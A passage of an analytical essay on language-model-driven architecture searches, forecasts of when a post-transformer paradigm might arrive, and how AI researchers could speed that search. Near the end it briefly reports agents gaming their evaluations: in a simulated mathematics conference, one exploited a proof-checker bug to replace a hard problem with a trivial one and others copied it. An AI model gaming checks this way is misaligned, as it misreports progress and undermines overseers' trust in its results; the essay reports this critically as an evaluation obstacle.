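| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11 | +0.07 | 16.26 |

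The best design gained nearly three times as much over DeltaNet as Mamba2 did, but these differences are small and the scores are noisy. Gated DeltaNet, which its designers introduced as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, largely because of a 6.6-point drop on one test. The finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search and 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on the new tests as proof that the improvements aren't an artefact of the search. It does suggest that some of the improvement is real, but also that more than half of the gain on the original tests came from fitting them. The perplexities are better evidence, because all five finalists predict Wikipedia text at least slightly better than every baseline.

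The comparison also gives every model the same number of tokens, although the new designs trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. DeltaNet could have been trained on 48 per cent more text in the time the slowest finalist took. Some of the new designs' advantage would disappear if every model had the same computing resources, but how much is unknown. The table also has no ordinary transformer, so the results don't show whether the search found a rival to full attention.

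The instructions to the language model confine the search to replacements for one kind of layer, although Xu and colleagues call the search space open, in contrast to the fixed lists of earlier searches. The new layer must keep the same inputs and outputs, leave the main dimensions alone, and avoid quadratic computation, which excludes ordinary attention. The proposals also stayed close to known work. A language model traced the origin of each design idea and attributed 52 per cent to the human papers, 38 per cent to the system's own experiments and 10 per cent to neither. For the 105 successful designs, it attributed 7 per cent to neither. Most of the finalists send each token through several parallel paths, some short-range and some long-range, and use learned gates to weigh the results.

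ASI-Arch limits how large an improvement its search can find by discarding any design whose training loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's. It assumes that such a low loss comes from a coding error that lets the network see the tokens it should be predicting. That is usually the right explanation, and the best of the 105 designs was only 5.9 per cent below DeltaNet. But by the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer at equal compute lowers the loss by about 9 per cent when the transformer's loss is 5.3, and by about 13 per cent when it is 4.4. A search that started from the LSTM under the same rule might therefore have discarded the transformer.

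### Genesys and single-agent searches

Genesys, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College, allowed a wider range of designs. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) seeded it with five architectures, including a GPT-style transformer and Mamba2. The system breaks each design into a tree of units, and its language models either rewrite one unit or combine units from two designs. It trained 1,062 new designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters.

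The best design found in *Language Modeling by Language Models* averaged 61.81 on nine tests at 350 million parameters, while the transformer it started from averaged 61.78. The other four finalists scored between 59.05 and 60.61, below three of the five designs the search started from. The paper's abstract reports that the discovered designs outperform known ones on six of the nine tests, which is true only if one picks the best of the five finalists separately for each test. The best design overall beats the original transformer on five. It is itself a transformer with a modified attention layer, although the search was free to move to other kinds of architecture.

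Feedback from experiments helped Genesys improve its designs. After 300 designs, the average fitness of its population had risen by 4.1 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for a version without that feedback. But the gains were slowing. Fitness was up 5.9 per cent after 500 designs and 7.1 per cent after 1,000. The last 500 designs therefore added less than a third as much as the first 300, and Cheng and colleagues see signs of convergence.

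Progress slowed in the same way for a single agent on a much longer project. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a language model that spent ten weeks improving an unusual image classifier, a transformer whose attention compares the channels of an image instead of its regions. The agent ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, and kept only the changes that helped. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.7 to 96.6 per cent. About 80 per cent of the gain came from the agent's first idea, adding a feed-forward block, a standard part of transformers that the starting design lacked.

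Later, 29 experiments in a row yielded six improvements averaging 0.17 points. The agent left this plateau only after people gave it access to research papers and permission to change the code more freely. It had no way to tell that it had exhausted one kind of change. In the last phase, it wrote in its notes that it needed to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same block. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule of keeping only changes that help. Under that rule, an agent can't reach a design whose parts are useless until they are all in place.

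In AgentNAS, a system built by Jeong and colleagues, a language model designs a network and then defines up to 20 slots in it, with up to eight options for each. A conventional search program then looks for the best combination. The resulting networks beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, mostly small ones such as classifying images or heart rhythms. The language model improved designs quickly and then stalled, but on several tasks the search program improved them further.

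The results depended heavily on which designs were in the search space. Randomly sampling 160 designs from the space that the language model had defined gave error rates of 0.46, 11.3 and 33.5 per cent on three tasks, compared with 13.0, 69.1 and 38.5 per cent for 1,000 designs sampled from a more general space. Within the smaller space, it made little difference whether the program evolved designs or picked them at random. On a task about fluid flow, one model's list of options contained no real alternative for the layer that mattered most, and the search couldn't improve on the original. When Jeong and colleagues tried giving every operation its own slot, the number of combinations rose to as many as $10^{90}$. The main difficulty is therefore deciding which few options to include, and a space small enough to search is useful only if those options have been chosen well.

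### Architecture against tuning

Any of these agents might owe its gains to better hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate, rather than to better designs. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) separated the two by comparing agents that used the same language model. One agent could change anything about a small transformer of about 8.6 million parameters, while the control agent could change only hyperparameters. Each run had about 100 five-minute attempts. Wijaya repeated the comparison on English text, proteins, and SMILES strings, which write a molecule as a short line of characters (ethanol is "CCO"). The table gives the average best error in bits per byte, where lower is better.

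| Data | Starting design | Hyperparameters only | Architecture and hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| SMILES strings | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

Changes to the architecture accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement on English text. They accounted for none of it on SMILES strings, where the restricted agent did better because it didn't spend attempts on architectural changes. The protein results were too close to support a conclusion.

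The result for text answers the worry about tuning, at least in this setting, but it is weaker evidence that agents can find new architectures. The changes that helped most widely included gated feed-forward blocks and sharing keys and values between attention heads, which were already common in large models but missing from the starting design. The agent also didn't clearly beat a program that picked architectures at random, since the difference on text wasn't statistically significant. All 41 changes that Wijaya tested for transfer carried over between the three kinds of data with less than 1 per cent loss, although the agent had arrived at different designs for each. He concludes that the designs differed because of the order in which the agent tried changes. At this size, many different designs seem to do about equally well.

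### The price of a trial

ASI-Arch's exploration stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours for 1,773 designs, or 5.6 GPU-hours each. At that rate, testing all 625 four-layer patterns from the earlier count would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 3.5 hours on 1,000 GPUs. Testing all $1.8\times10^{19}$ free arrangements of two layer types would take a million GPUs about 12 billion years.

In a decade, a million GPUs could run about 16 billion such trials, enough to try every combination of 33 yes-or-no decisions. Faster trials don't help much. Training a model with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens takes about $1.2\times10^{17}$ operations, which a modern chip could do in five minutes at $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. If software became that efficient, the same GPUs could run about a trillion trials in a decade, enough to cover 39 decisions.

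Compute limits how many larger trials a search can run. Testing all 625 patterns with $10^{22}$ operations each would take 6 per cent of the compute used in a single training run of $10^{26}$ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025. With $10^{24}$ operations each, the tests would take more compute than six such runs. The plan for Genesys was therefore to train 1,000 models at the smallest size and five at the largest. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, those five needed about nine times as much compute as the 1,000.

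A search doesn't have to try every architecture, as the earlier argument about sampling showed, and even a disappointing search gives some information. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 trials and found no design far better than the rest. If one in 600 of its proposals had been that good, it would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Either such designs are rarer than that among those language models currently propose, or a small test doesn't reveal them.

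### Screening at small scale

The second possibility is the harder problem, because faster chips don't solve it. Suppose that the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute for two designs. The established one has an exponent of 0.093, the figure for the modern transformer in the comparison with LSTMs. A newcomer has 0.100, but with the $1.2\times10^{17}$ operations of an ASI-Arch trial its removable loss is 5 per cent higher. The newcomer draws level once compute has grown by a factor $r$ such that

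$$r^{\,0.100-0.093}=1.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx 1{,}060.$$

With $10^{26}$ operations, the new design's removable loss would be 9 per cent lower than the established design's, which would need 2.8 times as much compute to match it. ASI-Arch's final test used 975 times the compute of an exploration trial, so the new design would have almost caught up by then, but the first filter would already have removed it. A design that started 5 per cent ahead with an exponent of 0.086 would pass both filters and lose its lead at about the same point. The widening gap between the LSTM and the transformer shows that exponents can differ by this much or more.

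In ASI-Arch's published results, test scores at 20 million parameters were a poor predictor of scores at 340 million. HyenaMAFR, the design with the highest test score at 20 million, was 4.1 points ahead of Gated DeltaNet at that size. At 340 million it was 1.3 points ahead, which put it in the lower half of the 105 designs. The best design at 340 million had been only 0.4 points ahead of Gated DeltaNet at the smaller size. The ten designs with the highest test scores at 20 million averaged about 43.5 at 340 million, as did all 105 designs.

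Chance explains part of this. The small models answered 500 questions on each of seven tests, and an average over that many questions varies by about 0.8 points by chance, so the designs with the top scores were mostly lucky. Rankings by loss carried over to the larger models somewhat better. The ten designs with the lowest loss at 20 million parameters averaged 3.425 at 340 million, and the ten with the highest averaged 3.448, in a group that ranged from 3.400 to 3.469. But the largest lead over Gated DeltaNet shrank from 0.26 to 0.077, while the loss itself fell by only a quarter. Some of that may be because the larger models were trained on only three tokens per parameter, far below Chinchilla's twenty, and such short training favours designs that learn quickly at the start.

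Longer training also changes how architectures rank. When Wijaya trained 20 architectures for both five minutes and two hours, the rank correlation between the results was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Safdar and Saadeldin found that three training choices their agent had settled on with a small model had the opposite effect with a larger model on harder images. The agent didn't recheck these choices until people told it to.

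Better procedure might prevent some of these errors. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examines the same problem in the choice of training data, using more than 20,000 runs. At standard learning rates, small models' rankings of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with large models' rankings. Much lower learning rates made the small models considerably more reliable. A similar change may work for architectures. It would remove errors caused by poor settings, but it couldn't reveal an advantage that appears only in models larger than those tested.

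### A steady count of discoveries

Xu and colleagues report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in a straight line throughout the search, and conclude that there is "no saturation in sight", which would mean the space of designs is far from explored. But drawing designs at random and counting those above a fixed bar would also produce a straight line. If a share $p$ of the draws clears the bar, $n$ draws yield about $pn$ successes, however small or uninteresting the space. In this search the share was 5.9 per cent.

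The number of records would be more informative. If 1,773 designs were random draws from a source that never improved, the expected number of times that one beat all its predecessors would be

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{1773}\approx 8,$$

and most of these records would come early. The same random source would thus produce a steady stream of 105 discoveries and hardly any progress after the first few hundred trials. ASI-Arch did better than a random source, since the average raw loss and test scores of its 50 best designs kept improving. It also improved more slowly than the count of discoveries suggests. In a later rerun with a newer language model, 120 attempts were enough to find a loss 6.4 per cent below DeltaNet's, slightly more than the best of the original 105 had managed, though the baseline loss differed between the two runs.

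The criteria for success were also lenient. Three quarters of all proposals passed the first filter, and 70 per cent of those retested earned the label. The successful designs resemble one another. All 105 test scores at 340 million parameters lie within 2.2 points, some designs share a name because the system generated nearly the same design twice, and 78 per cent of the successful designs found after trial 900 descend directly from designs found before that trial. When the system turned its findings into general rules and applied them to three other recurrent layers, Mamba2 gained 0.35 points and HGRN2 gained 0.14. A weaker layer called GLA gained 2.05, which brought it to 47.60, just below the unmodified versions of Mamba2 (47.84) and HGRN2 (47.67).

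ASI-Arch therefore most likely found the same few kinds of improvement many times. This is consistent with the claim that the space of architectures is limited, since that claim counts designs as different only if they perform differently at scale. It is equally consistent with a large space of which the system explored only a small part, because all its proposals started from the same layer and the same papers and were barred from using ordinary attention.

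### Evidence that would support a decade

Evidence for "explored within a decade" would have to show that a search's best result at equal compute had stopped improving, and that searches from other starting points had stopped at the same level. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares designs more fairly on compute than ASI-Arch did. Sixteen agents based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, have 80 rounds to design a layer for models of about 150 million parameters, and the best design is then compared with Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention at 1.3 billion. Every model is trained with the same total number of operations, so a design that needs more operations per token is trained on less text. The full runs at the smaller size use about 100 times as much compute as an ASI-Arch trial, and the agents' feedback includes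 tests of recall. However, the agents still search only for linear attention designs.

Overlap between searches could turn the size of the space into something researchers can estimate. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next one. If one search finds $n_1$ kinds of good design, a second finds $n_2$, and $m$ kinds appear in both, the total is roughly

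$$N\approx\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

If two searches each found 40 kinds of architecture, with 20 in common, the overlap would suggest about 80 kinds in all. With only two in common, the estimate would be 800. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every kind is equally easy to find. Searches by language models that have read the same papers violate both assumptions, which makes the estimate too low. Researchers would also have to decide when two designs are of the same kind, which requires testing them at several sizes.

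The filters also need an audit. ASI-Arch never retested the 423 designs it rejected at 20 million parameters. If researchers trained a random 60 of them at a much larger size and none were good, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the rejections were mistakes. About 20 of the 423 could still be good, and finding a rare exception would take a far larger sample.

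A harder test would be to train a language model only on text from before 2014, when attention entered translation systems, and see whether it invents something like attention on a realistic budget. Today's models can't be tested this way because their training data describes attention. The agent that added a feed-forward block in its first experiment was recalling a standard part, so its success is little evidence of how long a search would take to find a part that isn't in any paper.

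Finally, the tests would have to measure the abilities that people think require a new architecture. ASI-Arch and Genesys judged designs by prediction error or short tests of language and reasoning. Neither tested whether a model could learn something one day and use it the next, so a design with this ability would have received no credit for it and might have lost its place to one that answered a few more multiple-choice questions correctly.

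## Forecasts and expert opinion on the next architecture

Automated searches haven't shown how long it would take to find a new architecture, so forecasts have to rely on the history of the field or on what researchers expect. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the field's history in a 2026 essay answering people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too distant to worry about. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs one, then asks how different it would have to be and how long the field usually takes to produce something that different.

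Alexander lists six discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of artificial neurons) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human judgements in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He then asks which of these AGI would build on. He argues that it will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Sceptics usually think the field went wrong at the transformer. So AGI may need an advance as big as the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote, or at worst one as big as deep learning, which was sixteen.

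### From an age to a probability

Alexander turns these ages into forecasts with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Let $a$ be the time since the last advance. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between that advance and the next, so the fraction $u$ of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole gap is then $a/u$ years long, and the remaining wait is $a/u-a$. The wait is at most $t$ years if $u$ is at least $a/(a+t)$, and the probability of that is

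$$P(\text{advance within } t \text{ years})=1-\frac{a}{a+t}=\frac{t}{t+a}.$$

| Time from 2026 | Advance the size of the transformer ($a=9$) | Advance the size of deep learning ($a=16$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |
| 50 years | 85% | 76% |

Alexander stresses the early part of the distribution. The rule gives a one-in-four chance of an advance the size of the transformer within three years, and of one the size of deep learning within about five, which is roughly when people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will arrive. He calls the rule a useful upper bound on the wait, because he expects progress to be faster than it implies. But it also leaves a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 81 years for an advance the size of the transformer.

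The rule uses only one fact about AI, the date of the last advance. It is hard to refute from history, because a random moment in any gap between advances has an even chance of falling in the first half, whatever the gap's length. Someone who applied the rule in 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have put the chance of another advance by 1987 at 50%, but on Alexander's list the next one came in 2010.

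The forecast also depends on which events count. The last two entries on the list changed how developers train and run transformers, not the architecture. The chance of another advance within ten years is 83 per cent if the reasoning models of 2024 count as the latest one, but 45 per cent if the last real advance was attention, which translation systems used from 2014. The list also leaves out backpropagation, convolution, the LSTM and residual connections, so the long gap before 2010 is partly due to Alexander's selection.

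Using several gaps instead of one doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, with every rate equally likely beforehand. If $n$ more advances followed the first one on a list over $T$ years, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging over the rates gives

$$P=1-\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{n+1},$$

which is the earlier formula when $n=0$. The table applies it to different selections from Alexander's list, with 1955 as the date of the first neural networks.

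| Advances counted | Years of history | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 53% |
| Deep learning, transformer | 16 | 62% |
| Deep learning and everything after it | 16 | 86% |
| Everything up to the transformer | 71 | 41% |
| All six | 71 | 55% |

The answer depends heavily on who draws up the list, and that person already knows which ideas turned out to matter. In 2017 the transformer was a new method for translating between languages. Its successor may already exist in a paper that nobody would yet put on such a list.

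AGI may also need more than one advance. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least $k$ advances within $t$ years is $\left(\frac{t}{t+a}\right)^k$. For advances the size of the transformer, the chance within ten years is 53 per cent for at least one, 28 per cent for at least two and 15 per cent for at least three. Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as putting the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50 per cent. If we split that evenly between one and two, the chance that the field has all the ideas it needs within ten years is about 70 per cent. Hassabis's estimate of the chance that nothing is missing contributes 50 of those percentage points, and only the other 20 depend on the rule. The calculation also assumes that the next big advance will be one AGI needs, but it might instead be a cheaper way to do what transformers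 already do.

### From discovery to use

Even if someone discovers a new architecture, developers may not build on it, or may take years to do so. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which developers have now done. A laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it as much compute as it needs. The chance of having a transformer-sized advance in use within ten years would be 50 per cent if the delay shrank to one year, and 36 per cent if it were five years again.

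Recent open models are evidence for the shorter delay when a new part fits into a transformer. Hyperconnections, for example, went from publication to use in a very large model in four months. A design that replaced the transformer would need new software and training recipes, and perhaps different chips.

Alexander's forecast fits awkwardly with his other prediction, that frontier laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If he is right about the laboratories, the date of adoption depends on when scaling fails. Until then, the organisations with the most compute will contribute little to the search, although his forecast requires continued discoveries.

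He adds that the new paradigm would probably progress at the same rate as the old one, so extrapolating from language models may work even if they are a dead end. The one architecture change that researchers have measured carefully is a counterexample, because in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues the transformer's error fell faster with compute than the LSTM's.

A different objection is that people expect AGI soon mainly because language models have succeeded, so anyone who thinks these models will fail has lost that reason and shouldn't assume that a replacement is close. Lindy's law doesn't answer this objection, since it would give the same forecast for a field that had made no progress towards intelligence. Answering it requires a reason to expect the search to go faster now than before.

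### More compute and more researchers

The usual reason is that the inputs to research are growing quickly. Alexander points out that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented in science. Compute has grown even faster. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth of the largest training runs, roughly fourfold a year over the past decade, to chips that improved about 1.5-fold a year and investment that rose about 2.5-fold a year. They think AI development might continue at its overall pace until the end of the decade without major obstacles. Compute can't keep quadrupling every year indefinitely, so on this argument researchers will explore more of the space of architectures in these few years than in the decades that follow.

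Whether that is true depends on how we measure a search. Suppose the compute for experiments quadruples every year from 2026 to 2030 and then stays level. Researchers would then use about 7.5 times as much compute from 2031 to 2040 as in the five years before. If every experiment has the same chance of success, the later period is more promising. But the running total of compute doubles ten times in the first five years and only about three times in the next ten. If we have no idea whether the right design will take a thousand experiments or a billion, each doubling of the total is about equally likely to reach it. Researchers would then be about three times as likely to find it from 2026 to 2030 as from 2031 to 2040.

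The second assumption fits better with how little we know, but it predicts too many advances. If cumulative compute replaces years in Alexander's rule, each quadrupling of cumulative compute has a three-in-four chance of bringing an advance. The chance of seeing no other advance as large as the transformer between the end of its first year and 2026 would then have been about 1 in 87,000. Unless such an advance has gone unrecognised, either compute doesn't lead to new architectures or very little of it has been used to look for them.

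A forecast based on the number of researchers is less extreme. If that number grows by 20 per cent a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), researchers will do more than six times as much work in the next ten years as in the last nine, and the estimated chance of a transformer-sized advance rises from 53 to 87 per cent.

This assumes that advances don't get harder to make. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, an increase of 6 or 7 per cent a year. If AI research is similar, the 87 per cent in the example falls to a little under 80. Alexander thinks that more researchers and harder problems usually cancel out, which is compatible with the history of chips and would bring the forecast back to 53 per cent.

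Most of the new effort also goes into refining existing designs. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts mainly in response to a ceiling, and researchers haven't clearly reached one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives a commercial reason why continual learning is neglected. Each customer would need its own copy of the model, and whatever that copy had learned would be lost when the developer released a better model, which now happens every few months. Other commenters replied that continual learning is the main bottleneck, and that more of the same training can't add it to a model that learned by imitation.

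A small share of the effort can be enough if the total keeps growing. If 1 per cent of research compute goes to new designs and the total quadruples every year, that 1 per cent will equal today's total in a little over three years. The growing-inputs argument fails only if the share shrinks about as fast as the total grows. There are no public figures for this share, but funding gives a rough impression. Transformer reports that three companies pursuing alternatives, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs, have each raised about $1 billion or somewhat more. Adding $310 million for Odyssey and $13.5 million for Unreasonable Labs brings the sum to at least $3.3 billion, which has to last for years. OpenAI alone was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025.

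Falling computing prices could also bring in groups without such funding. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and may cost around $30,000 by 2030. If a university group devised an architecture that learned as efficiently as a person, it could then afford to test it.

### What surveys of experts asked

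The survey result that sceptics of scaling cite comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers worked on a report about 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and gathered feedback from the wider community. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent were academics, 19 per cent worked in companies, and just over half were from North America.

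The people who build the largest models are therefore at most a small part of the sample, and their opinions could differ greatly from the average without changing it much. The total would still be 76 per cent if only half of the corporate respondents had doubts and 82 per cent of the others did. Reasoning models were also new when the panel did its work, and respondents may have disagreed about whether such models counted as a current approach.

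The survey question was about current approaches in general, although the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows it to language models. Someone would answer "unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed a new kind of network, robots, better data or a new training method for transformers. The result is therefore good evidence that academics doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, but hardly any evidence about architecture. AAAI (2025) also reports that 75 per cent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was impeding research.

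More recent is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
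2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80 per cent and a median year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80 per cent, and 2047 as the year. The years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives the experts a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

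These forecasts are much more cautious than Alexander's but don't contradict it. By his rule, the chance of a transformer-sized advance by 2039 is 59 per cent. An expert could accept that figure and still put the chance of AGI at 20 per cent, by assuming that AGI needs several advances or that companies will take years to make a system good at every occupation.

The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks an AI model would complete with 80 per cent success would be those that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. But this forecast concerns progress within the present paradigm, and underestimating that doesn't show whether the experts are right or wrong about the next one.

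Questions that ask panelists to predict what other panelists will think are a further complication. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, thanks the institute for revising its report after a critic found an error connected with a question of this type. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all five had moved their dates earlier in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

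In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights don't give the answers. Neither survey's headline question distinguishes a missing architecture from a missing training method, or covers how long a search would take. A more useful question would be how likely it is that the most capable language model in 2036 will have no layer that keeps a separate record of earlier tokens. Forecasters could score their answers without agreeing on what AGI is.

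### What people who want a new approach are building

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closest to answering that question in early 2026, when he bet that researchers would find another architecture "as big of a gain" over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. He also said that he would use AI to help look for it. Marcus quotes both remarks in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

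Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, takes the remark as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman's bet that a better architecture exists doesn't imply that AGI requires one. The gain from such an architecture might also be less important than it sounds. Estimates of the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM range from about 7-fold in the historical data to about 350-fold in an extrapolation from small experiments. When compute grows fourfold a year, these equal 1.4 and 4.2 years of growth. An architecture that saved that much compute would be extremely valuable to OpenAI, but if that were its only benefit, scaling would reach the same capabilities a few years later.

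Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He cites Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" and a delay to a model at Meta, and both might have more to do with those companies than with scaling. He has held since at least 2022 that scaling won't lead to AGI and that the field needs new architectures. Alexander says Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

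Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, is building one such combination at Unreasonable Labs. His system pairs a language model with an explicit graph of concepts that can change after deployment. He compares a language model to a net, which always has holes however densely it is woven. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and its answer looked similar to them, so the example doesn't show that the graph was necessary.

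Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, has a more developed alternative called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). While a language model predicts the next token itself, a JEPA turns both what it has seen and what it must predict into vectors, and predicts the second vector from the first. This lets it ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Training has to prevent the network from turning everything into the same vector, because it would then always predict correctly and learn nothing. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model, let a robot move objects it had not encountered before. LeCun's company AMI Labs wants to add actions, so that an agent can predict the results of different moves before acting.

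Despite the name, JEPA mainly changes what a network learns to predict, and Meta's versions use transformers to compute the vectors. LeCun could therefore be right about language models even if no better architecture than the transformer exists. The same is true of David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. He wants systems to learn entirely from their own experience, as his game-playing program AlphaZero did, instead of from human text.

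Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says only that the field needs research again. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the age of research has returned, "just with big computers". A reader of Astral Codex Ten guessed that Sutskever's company, SSI, must be working on a new paradigm.

These people agree that something is missing but disagree about what. Their agreement is some evidence against pure scaling, though several of them have raised money based on that view. Their disagreement suggests that the search isn't close to an end, because the candidates differ in their data, training and use of explicit rules as well as in their networks. Genewein and colleagues' report lists a still wider range, including spiking neurons (which communicate in brief pulses, as in the brain), analogue computing and pretraining by reinforcement learning.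 Of the routes to more capable AI that they consider, they think only scaling has a history to which researchers can fit a forecasting model. This is a reason to treat Alexander's percentages, like Lindy's law itself, as roughly a way of expressing ignorance.

### AI systems as researchers

All these forecasts could be too slow if AI systems take over the search. Genewein and colleagues argue that even systems less capable than AGI may speed up the research that a new paradigm needs. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking compute from other work, or within weeks by installing new machines. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the same money would buy 18 times as many copies after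 about 15 months.

But more researchers don't shorten a training run. If a share $s$ of a project's time goes into waiting for experiments, and AI makes the rest $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $k=10$, the speedup is 1.8, and no value of $k$ raises it above 2. Under Alexander's rule, doubling the pace of research would make the next ten years count as twenty and raise the chance of a transformer-sized advance from 53 to 69 per cent. A tenfold speedup would raise it to 92 per cent, but that would require cutting the waiting time to less than a tenth of the total. AI researchers might manage this partly by choosing experiments better, since projects that need fewer runs also involve less waiting.

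Each improvement could also speed up research further by making AI systems better at finding the next one. Suppose a first improvement speeds up research by 10 per cent and each round brings a further gain $r$ times as large as the one before. If $r$ is 0.5, the gains level off at a total of 20 per cent. If $r$ is 0.9, they level off at 100 per cent. The total keeps growing without limit only if $r$ is at least 1. Genewein and colleagues think the gains could either level off or keep growing, and find no historical precedent for estimating the equivalent of $r$. They suggest that researchers look for scaling laws of recursive improvement in early data, and point to metrics that Chan and colleagues have proposed for tracking how much of AI research is automated.

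They consider evaluation one of the most plausible obstacles. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, found faster ways to multiply matrices, and a computer can check such a result immediately. A new architecture is harder to check because small tests like ASI-Arch's can miss an advantage that appears only at scale. Automated researchers also tend to exploit flaws in whatever measures their success. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the method.

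AI systems may also lack the concepts that the search needs, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They think a current model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and have no way to form them. If they are right, automated research would greatly speed up the search through combinations of known parts but do much less to speed up the invention of new ones. Nobody has run the experiment. The mathematical results that AI systems have produced in 2026 make the barrier less certain than it seemed a year earlier, though mathematics is a favorable case because a program can often check the answer.
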